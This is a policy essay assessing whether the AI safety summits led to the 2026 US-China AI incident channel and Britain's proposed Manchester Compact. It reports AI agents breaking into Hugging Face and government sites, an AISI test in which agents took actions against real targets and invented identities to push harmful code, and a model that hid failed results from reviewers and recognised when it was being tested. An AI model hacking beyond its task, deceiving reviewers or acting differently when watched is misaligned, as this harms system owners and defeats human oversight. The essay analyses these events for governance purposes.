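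Xi's visit produced two AI agreements. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both in nearly the same words, but wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese text has "AI" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government did not say so.

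CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no breakthrough in the visit but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel is the most concrete result. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said either side should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

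These details determine whether the channel would be useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the company took a week to discover it. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A prompt call from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake, but only if the company had noticed the break-in and told the government, and someone had decided that the case was serious enough to warrant a call.

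Bessent set out more ambitious plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange planned for that month, or discussed testing.

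After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no military agreement, so for now the evidence for one is the American account. Such an agreement would also not restrict which models companies build or release.

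The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead, which is a reason to keep building quickly regardless of what the two sides tell each other about accidents.

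### Did the talks use anything from the summits?

The agenda resembles those of earlier summits. Testing before release was the subject of the smaller Bletchley session, which China did not join. The Seoul statement on safety institutes, which China did not sign, included plans to monitor safety incidents. Both governments had accepted at Bletchley that people could lose control of AI. Someone who favours the channel claim could argue that three years of summits made these subjects ordinary for diplomats, so Trump and Xi could agree on them within a few months.

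But the official statements do not mention Bletchley, Seoul, the International AI Safety Report or the network, and the same ideas were available elsewhere. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents in June 2026. California already required companies to report such incidents, and the break-ins that summer had shown why governments might want a warning. There is also no sign that CAISI or China's AI Safety Association took part, although they would be the natural participants in an exchange about testing.

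The reported motives also suggest that the summits did not lead to the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. On either account, the two governments entered talks because they were watching each other, which they would have done without a shared scientific report.

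The best evidence for a connection is indirect. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw growing agreement about risks across international forums. They attributed it partly to the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, which describe many of the same dangers, but they were not speaking specifically about the talks between Washington and Beijing. Still, officials on both sides may well have read the International AI Safety Report, and they would have little reason to say so in a joint announcement, especially the American officials.

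The exchange on testing would be the first real opportunity to use something the summits produced. The network's July 2026 guidance is public, the United States helped to write it, and it covers the kind of automated test that two governments that distrust each other could compare without revealing secrets. American officials could give it to their Chinese counterparts at the next meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

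## Is Britain's proposed Manchester Compact a result of the summits?

The Manchester Compact takes some of its content from the summits, but not its form. It is a proposed international agreement on AI safety that Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, wants the G20 to adopt in 2027. Both the United States and China are G20 members. Burnham relies on AISI for his evidence and the draft standards, and his four principles overlap with the Seoul commitments. But so far only Britain has proposed the compact, and its prospects depend heavily on the US government, which opposes global controls on AI.

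### From New York to Manchester

Burnham first described the plan to reporters in September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly. He said Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI because of its relations with the European Union, the United States and China, and because of its expertise, including AISI's. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that warnings from people who know the technology had made Burnham think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger".

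In his speech to the assembly on 22 September, he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. He wanted countries to agree on common principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare for risks, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

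The plan got its name and most of its content on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, in which senior members of parliament question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants urgent international agreement:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
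2. **Transparency.** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20's leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. He therefore wants to start at the G20 summit that the United States is hosting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Before then, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss.

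### AISI's letter

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham the day before he addressed the committee. He asked them to publish the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that same afternoon.

The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the argument. Companies already use AI to develop their next models. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it pays its human researchers, not counting shares. As companies hand over more of this work to AI, development could speed up and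 leave people less time to assess each new model.

De Zoete and Burnikell know of no method that ensures a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and they see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable models. Development could therefore accelerate just as people become less able to monitor the AI systems doing it. They stress that they "remain highly uncertain", but conclude that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

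The argument depends on two claims, that AI development is getting faster and that oversight is not keeping up. Faster development would be much less worrying with adequate oversight, and weak oversight matters less while models can do little damage. The evidence for faster development comes mostly from figures the companies had published, which any government could have cited. AISI's own tests matter more for the claim about oversight.

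One set of tests measured how long a hacking task AI can complete without help. That length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which would take two years at the old rate and less than 15 months at the newer one.

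AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 per cent when it could also read the written reasoning. That is bad for oversight, because people cannot read everything that large teams of AI agents do and increasingly need other models to check it. The model suspected in 85 per cent of runs that it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use might be worse.

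None of this shows whether or when AI will escape control. The letter's case for the second and third guardrails is stronger than its case for any particular limit, because a government that is highly uncertain about a danger first needs to know what is happening inside the companies.

The letter cannot have caused the plan for a G20 agreement, which Burnham had announced two months earlier, but it may have changed what he wanted the agreement to include. In September he spoke about transparency, access and preparedness, while in November he put human control first and called it the core principle. The letter was probably not the only reason for the change, because a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before had also made the subject more urgent.

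### What came from the summits

AISI is the clearest link between the compact and the summits. Britain set it up around the time of the Bletchley summit. It has since briefed Burnham on the danger and is drafting the standards for his plan, and he has offered its expertise to other governments and its independent evaluations to AI companies. Without it, he would have had to ask the companies for most of the evidence or wait for a new team to produce it.

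In July, before Burnham announced the plan, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) described AISI in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* as the anchor of Britain's leading role in international talks on AI. They pointed out that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and they credited Britain's work on the International AI Safety Report with strengthening its position. Their judgement supports the idea that Britain's investments in AISI and the report gave it influence it could use later.

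De Zoete led Britain's work on Bletchley and helped write the February 2025 memo on keeping the summits focused on advanced AI. He now runs AISI and advises a prime minister from a different party than the one that hosted Bletchley. If the channel claim is right, we would expect this kind of continuity in contacts. It also means that the government's main technical adviser on the compact has long favoured international agreements of this kind.

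The Prime Minister's Office did not mention Bletchley, Seoul, the International AI Safety Report or the network of institutes when it announced its plan for the compact. Leaving out the network is surprising, because Britain coordinates it, and offering AISI's help to other countries is close to what the network's members had planned to do together. The compact depends on AISI, a strong national institute, and for now makes no visible use of the network that the summits built around it.

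The network could still help with the draft standards. If AISI starts from the members' July guidance, which the United States helped to write, American officials will find it harder to dismiss the draft as a foreign invention. But the guidance leaves out tests of agents and advice on interpreting results, and the first guardrail would need both. Evaluators have to watch an AI system act to find out whether people can stop it when it is going wrong, and they need to agree on what counts as a failure.

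Burnham also chose the G20 over the summit series, although the next AI summit, in Geneva, is five months before the leaders meet in Manchester. His model is Gordon Brown, according to Politico's analysis as retold in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Brown was the last British leader to chair the G20, and he brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The G20 suits Burnham's purpose better than the network because it includes China, and better than Geneva because Britain will set the agenda.

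### How the guardrails compare with the Seoul commitments

The four guardrails cover much of what companies promised in Seoul, but they are shorter and vaguer, and they omit the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds.

| Manchester guardrail | Closest Seoul commitment | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Control: AI does what people want, and they can step in | Safeguards that keep severe risks within a threshold | Covers how AI behaves in general; sets no threshold |
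| Transparency: openness about risks and quick reporting of incidents | A published safety framework, public reports on its progress, and details shared with home governments | Adds the reporting of incidents; does not mention a framework |
| Independent verification: outside experts can check how developers manage risks | An explanation of how outsiders are involved, if at all | Stronger, because outsiders must be able to check |
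| AI for good: benefits for the public, and protection from bad actors | Protection against misuse and against theft of the model | Adds benefits such as medicine, a theme closer to Paris and Delhi |
| None | Thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Missing |
| None | No development or deployment if risks cannot be kept within the thresholds | Missing |
| None | Continued investment in managing risks, and clear responsibility inside the company | Missing |

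Suppose a company discovers during testing that its new model can switch off the software that monitors it. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have decided whether that ability is intolerable. If it is, and no safeguard works, the company should not release the model. Under the guardrails, the company would report the finding and let outside experts examine its response. The model would plainly fail the first guardrail, since people could not reliably step in, but nothing announced so far would require the company to stop.

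The compact would be stronger in another respect, because governments would adopt it and could make their companies comply. In Seoul, the companies could only promise to restrain themselves. The four guardrails are only headings, but the standards AISI is drafting could add thresholds or a rule for when to stop.

Burnham's advisers may not have worked from the Seoul text, despite the overlap. California already requires companies to report serious incidents, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. On those two points the guardrails are closer to existing laws than to the Seoul commitments. The advisers certainly knew the commitments, which Britain had helped to negotiate, but they could have written the same four headings without them.

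### Agreement abroad before a law at home

Business Quarter reported in early December that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. In July 2025, a minister had said that the government still intended to legislate.

There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier AI companies are in the United States and China, so a British law could not easily control how they develop their models. Cavanaugh and Singer warned that it is unclear on what terms Britain will have access to the best models. If a strict national law led companies to release their models late in Britain, or not at all, the country would lose the benefits without making the rest of the world safer. An agreement that included the companies' home governments would avoid this.

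The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a weaker argument at the Labour Party conference that autumn. He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacks the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to train such models there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said in response that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but the law does not forbid the developer to train. The argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

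Britain could pass at least one useful law on its own, requiring companies to give AISI access to any frontier model sold in Britain, though a company might respond by not selling its model there. AISI can now examine a model before release only if the company agrees, which means Burnham is asking the G20 to endorse independent checks that his own institute cannot insist on. This became a practical problem in the same week as his speech in New York. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but it still has no right of access to the company's models.

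After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a committee of the UK Parliament asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering legal requirements. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty between many countries to regulate AI development, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Unlike a G20 compact, such a treaty would bind its parties.

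The government has a bill in progress, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it mainly covers the targets of attacks. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, brings data centres and IT providers into scope, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As the Prime Minister's Office describes the bill, a water company would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not. The government has also promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money makes it harder to dismiss the whole effort as talk, though the announcement does not say how much of it is for testing.

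This gives some support to the view that voluntary agreements delay binding law. The British government once planned an AI law but now says an international agreement has to come first. Even if the G20 adopts the compact on schedule, Britain could wait until the end of 2027 to legislate. But Narayan had argued against a bill on different grounds at the party conference, so the government may already have been reluctant to legislate, and the compact may have given it a better reason to wait.

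### The United States and the Miami meeting

On 1 September, well before Burnham named his compact, a White House official said that the United States would ask G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) reported this in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, when a two-day G20 meeting opened in North Carolina, the first in a series leading up to Miami. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios hosted the meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk took part by video. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

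The G20 cannot compel its members to do anything, but its agreed texts matter because governments cite them when they act at home, and officials find it hard to remove a sentence once leaders have accepted it. If leaders endorse the American request in Miami, Britain will begin its presidency with a text that rules out new bodies to supervise AI. That would be awkward for a plan that takes Brown as its model, since the G20 summit he chaired in 2009 created the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

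The American position leaves some room for the compact. The request concerns new institutions, and none of the four guardrails obviously needs one. Existing bodies could do the independent verification, with CAISI examining models in the United States and AISI doing so in Britain. Because of the earlier work on institutes, governments could agree on outside checks without first agreeing to create an inspectorate. CAISI would have to start publishing results again before other countries could rely on it.

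Human control may be the easiest guardrail to agree on in words, since Xi Jinping and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have both spoken of keeping AI under human control. It is also the hardest to verify, for the reasons in AISI's letter. Washington signed the Delhi declaration after severe risks had disappeared from the text, and a Manchester Compact that every G20 member accepts could omit them too.

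Britain has limited means of pressing the United States to accept more. It is developing an AI defence partnership with Washington while seeking rules that Trump rejects, and it may not want to risk the partnership for the sake of the rules. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings that it threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", according to Stanciuc. Politico's analysis, as retold by Enikos, also describes divisions within the British government, warnings from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Colleagues who know the subject better mocked Burnham in WhatsApp groups when he told the Liaison Committee it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent AI had become since July.

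Burnham could settle for a smaller group of countries. Enikos' headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Potential members include the countries behind an appeal for international control of AI, which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September, the day before his UN speech. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute responded to a joint statement by heads of state, probably the same appeal. He wanted governments to go further and press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*).

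Such a coalition would leave out the two countries where companies build the most capable models. Its members could still require anyone who sells a frontier model in their markets to accept independent checks, much as the European Union already imposes duties on American companies. Members, including Britain, would have to pass laws to do this.

The first real evidence will be the standards that AISI has promised before the Miami summit. They had apparently not appeared by 5 December. If the draft specifies which test results are too dangerous and what a developer must then do, AISI will have supplied something missing from the network's guidance, and legislators could use it even if the G20 never adopts it.

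## Would the same have happened without the summits?

Governments would probably have become interested in limits again even without the summits, because AI models became much better at hacking and in 2026 some of them broke into real systems during tests. The summits still gave Britain a public institute that could investigate such behaviour itself, brought forward the first international scientific assessment of AI by about two years, and seem to have pushed several companies to write safety frameworks. However, the promise that could have done the most to constrain companies lapsed.

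### The promises governments let go

The report, the network and the company commitments all survived, so looking only at them makes the summits' results seem more durable than they were. Several other promises that governments made at Bletchley and in Seoul lapsed or weakened.

| Promise | Who made it | What became of it | Could it have constrained a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the French summit | 27 countries and the EU, May 2024 | Lapsed; experts discussed thresholds, but governments agreed on none | Yes, if governments had enforced them |
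| See that outsiders test frontier models before and after release | 10 countries and the EU, with companies, November 2023 | Weakened; two institutes test some models with the companies' consent | Somewhat, since a bad result could delay a release |
| Share results with countries where a model will be used | The same group | Weakened; CAISI has stopped publishing its reports | Indirectly |
| Work towards shared testing standards | The same group; ministers in Seoul made a similar promise | Partly kept; the network has guidance on automated tests | Not by itself |
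| Support an international scientific report | Countries at Bletchley, November 2023 | Kept, except by the United States | No |

Ministers worded the first promise loosely. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers on thresholds and have "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. But they were specific about two dangers: a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

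*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took the promise as a sign that governments were willing to challenge the limits companies had set for themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) said a key next step for the summits was to agree on thresholds and on what to do when a model reaches one.

Research followed, but governments made no proposal. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports on a survey of 166 experts and a public consultation, both from the autumn before the Paris summit, and concludes that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. In Paris, AISI and the OECD brought AI experts together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of that session, gives the example of the American aviation regulator, which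 wants failures that prevent a safe landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Participants thought it would be hard to set such a number for AI, because models keep changing and there is little data on past accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The account ends with a list of open questions.

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* claims that Paris ignored the Seoul promises entirely. That is slightly too harsh, given this session, but the official programme did little to follow them up. According to RUSI, it also included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks by then. Even supporters of the summits seem to have dropped the thresholds. A month before Paris, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues,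 named the company commitments, the scientific report and the network as initiatives whose progress governments should check, but not the ministers' own promise. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* still found no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds.

Donald Trump's return to office does not fully explain this. Ministers had eight months before his inauguration, and there is no sign that they drafted a joint proposal. Part of the problem was technical, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's proposed solution is to measure the extra harm a model would cause in a year. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the damage that would have happened without AI.

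For example, suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. If the company releases the model only to trusted customers and this cuts exposure to a fifth, the extra harm falls to $25 million. A government could then set the same limit on extra harm for every company, even if companies describe their own thresholds differently.

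Anterola and colleagues could apply the method to hacking, though the resulting numbers were very uncertain. For biological weapons, one of the dangers ministers had named in Seoul, they found too little evidence to set a limit. Ministers could still have kept their promise without exact figures by naming abilities that no company should release without safeguards, as several companies had already done.

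The plan to test models before release did better. According to the UK government's record of the Bletchley session, governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries. The American and British institutes have run such tests, and CAISI now has agreements with five companies. Cooperation between governments has been weaker. In September 2026, Kelly cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

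The 2023 text partly supports this position, because it made each government responsible first for models developed in its own country. But it also said governments would share results with countries where people would use the models, and it recognised those countries' duty to protect their citizens. Britain can hardly protect its citizens in time if its institute gets a model only after release.

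Thresholds were the most constraining promise and lapsed most completely, which fits the view that the summits' products survived because they were harmless. The evidence for a general pattern is weaker, because testing before release can also constrain a company, yet in the United States it has spread to more companies under a government that dislikes regulation. Thresholds were also the hardest promise to keep, and governments may have dropped them for that reason.

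### Company frameworks and the Hiroshima process

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic's first one predates the Bletchley summit, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Companies had also made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023. The important difference in Seoul, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, was that the companies came from around the world, including China. That mattered less than it seemed, because no Chinese signatory has published a framework.

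The summits therefore don't explain the three frameworks that matter most. They are more likely to explain the other nine that METR counted in late 2025, from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies seem to have had no framework before Seoul, and the Paris deadline gave them a reason to write one. Companies also faced some pressure before the deadline. In November 2024, they gave detailed updates on their frameworks at a conference held by AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Dennis and colleagues.

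Some of the nine companies would have needed a framework soon anyway, because the EU's duties for providers of the most capable models began in August 2025, six months after the Paris deadline. The Seoul commitments may only have led companies that sell such models in Europe to write their frameworks half a year earlier, but they may be the main reason the other companies have one.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives Seoul a larger role, tracing efforts to define intolerable AI risks to the Seoul texts and describing how companies and campaigns such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines have continued them. This overstates Seoul's part in originating the idea, since Anthropic's framework came first, but Seoul probably helped it spread.

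The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had its own project for AI companies, the Hiroshima AI Process, which included a voluntary code of conduct. Leaders in Seoul already mentioned the code in their declaration, published by the Australian government. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported on how they manage risks, and the OECD analyses their answers. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), large developers had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones focused on specific risks and often informed clients through contracts.

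Without the summits, governments would still have received some safety information from the leading companies through the G7's Hiroshima process, but that process did not give them an institute that could check it. It would also have been a poor substitute for Bletchley as a meeting place for the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, because China is not in the G7.

The Hiroshima process has also lost political attention. Its reporting framework got an update in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. At the same meeting, the leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. Leaders evidently no longer need an AI summit to talk to these companies, though Bletchley may have helped make such meetings normal.

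### What the dates show

The break-ins of 2026 are the most obvious alternative explanation for the renewed interest in limits, but they can't explain several important rules that came before them.

| Date | Incidents and disclosures | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | | European code of practice; California's SB 53 |
| 2–12 June 2026 | | US executive order on AI and cybersecurity; export controls on Anthropic's models |
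| 18 June | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal; the public learns of it in September | |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announces an attack; OpenAI admits that its models carried it out | |
| 28 July | AISI discovers that agents in one of its tests have targeted real people and organisations | |
| Early August | Meta confirms that one of its models broke into another company's systems | |
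| 21–26 September | Australia and OpenAI disclose further incidents | UN panel's brief on loss of control; Burnham's UN speech; US-China dialogue on AI |
| Late November | Attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | Burnham sets out the Manchester Compact |

The European code and California's law came about a year before the break-ins became public, so the break-ins cannot have caused them. The two American measures in June 2026 also came before Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Officials may have known of earlier incidents that were still secret, but the models' growing ability to hack is enough to explain the June measures.

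The moves in September fit the incidents much better. All came within about ten weeks of OpenAI's admission, and the UN panel's brief discusses the Hugging Face attack directly. New disclosures kept the subject in the news. On 25 September, OpenAI said that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). It had found no sign of a compromise, but the next day it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. The US government announced its dialogue with China that same day, but this had been in preparation since May, so the incidents can at most have made it more urgent.

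Burnham announced his plan for a G20 agreement two months before the attack on the pensions department, so the attack cannot explain the plan. The attack forced services offline, and the Prime Minister's Office said that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. According to The Straits Times, Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He ordered a review of all departments' cyber defences and created a cabinet committee on AI. Almost any government would have done something similar after such an attack, whether or not it had hosted a summit.

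Some experts think companies had commercial reasons to publicise the incidents. In Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said that OpenAI had failed to contain its own test, and that its warning about the model's hacking skills also advertised the model. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, has its own reasons to publish criticism of American companies. But the suspicion is reasonable, and it is a reason to have investigators who don't sell AI models.

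### What a minister could do in July 2026

The comparison is easiest to make for Britain. A British minister reading OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 would need to know whether this was one company's mistake or a wider problem, whether she could trust the company's explanation, and what to ask developers to change.

With AISI in place, the minister already has people who can look into all three. That July, the institute was running a hacking exercise on seven models, with some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and took 19 actions against real targets, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These results were public by 9 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI's admission, so the minister would have known by then that the problem extended beyond one company.

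AISI could also tell that its own setup errors did not explain all the misbehaviour. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not yet say how far the agents had understood that their targets were real. It drew practical lessons from its mistakes, such as limiting internet access, watching tests as they run and checking that every task has a permitted solution. The minister could have asked every developer that tests agents to take the same precautions.

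The International AI Safety Report would have helped her less, because its latest edition came out before these incidents. By July she could also have read the UN panel's preliminary report, which covered many of the same topics.

The report was harder to replace two years earlier. At Bletchley, the countries agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" assessment, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The report's interim version appeared in May 2024, more than two years before the UN panel's first report. When California's governor asked for scientific evidence in September 2024, there was no comparable international report to use instead.

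If Britain had had neither AISI nor the report, the minister would still have had accounts from OpenAI and from Hugging Face, which had detected the attack on its own. She could have asked the National Cyber Security Centre for advice, and private researchers would have found some of the evidence. In September the research lab Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website, according to Ortutay.

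She would have lacked a government team that already knew how to test these models and had permission to test them without the usual filters. She would have had to hire specialists whom AI companies also wanted, build secure systems for them, and negotiate access with companies that had just been embarrassed. When Britain launched AISI in November 2023, the institute's first goal was to be ready for models due the following year. A new institute that took as long might have begun useful testing in 2027. This is only a guess, since a government in a crisis might work faster or pay a private evaluator.

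AISI's work also had a downside, because those 19 actions happened in its own test. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Without the institute, Britain would have known less about this danger, but one of the incidents would not have happened.

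AISI's access and findings are documented, but it is less clear whether Britain would have built such an institute without the Bletchley summit. The government launched AISI as its contribution to the summit's plan for testing, and the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up their own institutes by the time of the Seoul summit, according to a UK government press release. This suggests that the summit and Britain's example mattered. But Britain is a rich country with a strong interest in AI, and it might well have built one within the next two years anyway, especially as models became better at hacking.

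### How the two sides would reply

A defender of the summits can argue that the channel claim is about how well prepared governments are once something makes them want limits, so the incidents are not a rival explanation. American officials had no published threshold to apply when they used export controls against Anthropic. They might have had a clearer rule if ministers had kept their Seoul promise.

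This is a good argument for having thresholds but a weaker defence of the summits. Governments had promised thresholds by a deadline and had experts to help, yet they produced none. Anyone who credits the summit process for the surviving institute must also hold it responsible for the missing thresholds.

A sceptic can point out that the EU's AI Act, California's first bill and the American export controls show no visible influence from the Seoul commitments. Britain hosted the first summit and has the strongest institute, but it still has no AI law. Its institute can test a new American model only if the company agrees and the White House does not object.

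Sceptics are probably right that these governments would have acted anyway, but they might not have written the same rules. California's experts built on the International AI Safety Report, and the European code repeats some unusual wording from the Seoul commitments. Without the summits, the rules might have come later or rested on weaker evidence, although nobody can say by how much. Britain is harder for defenders of the summits to explain, because it had the evidence, the staff and three years to prepare.
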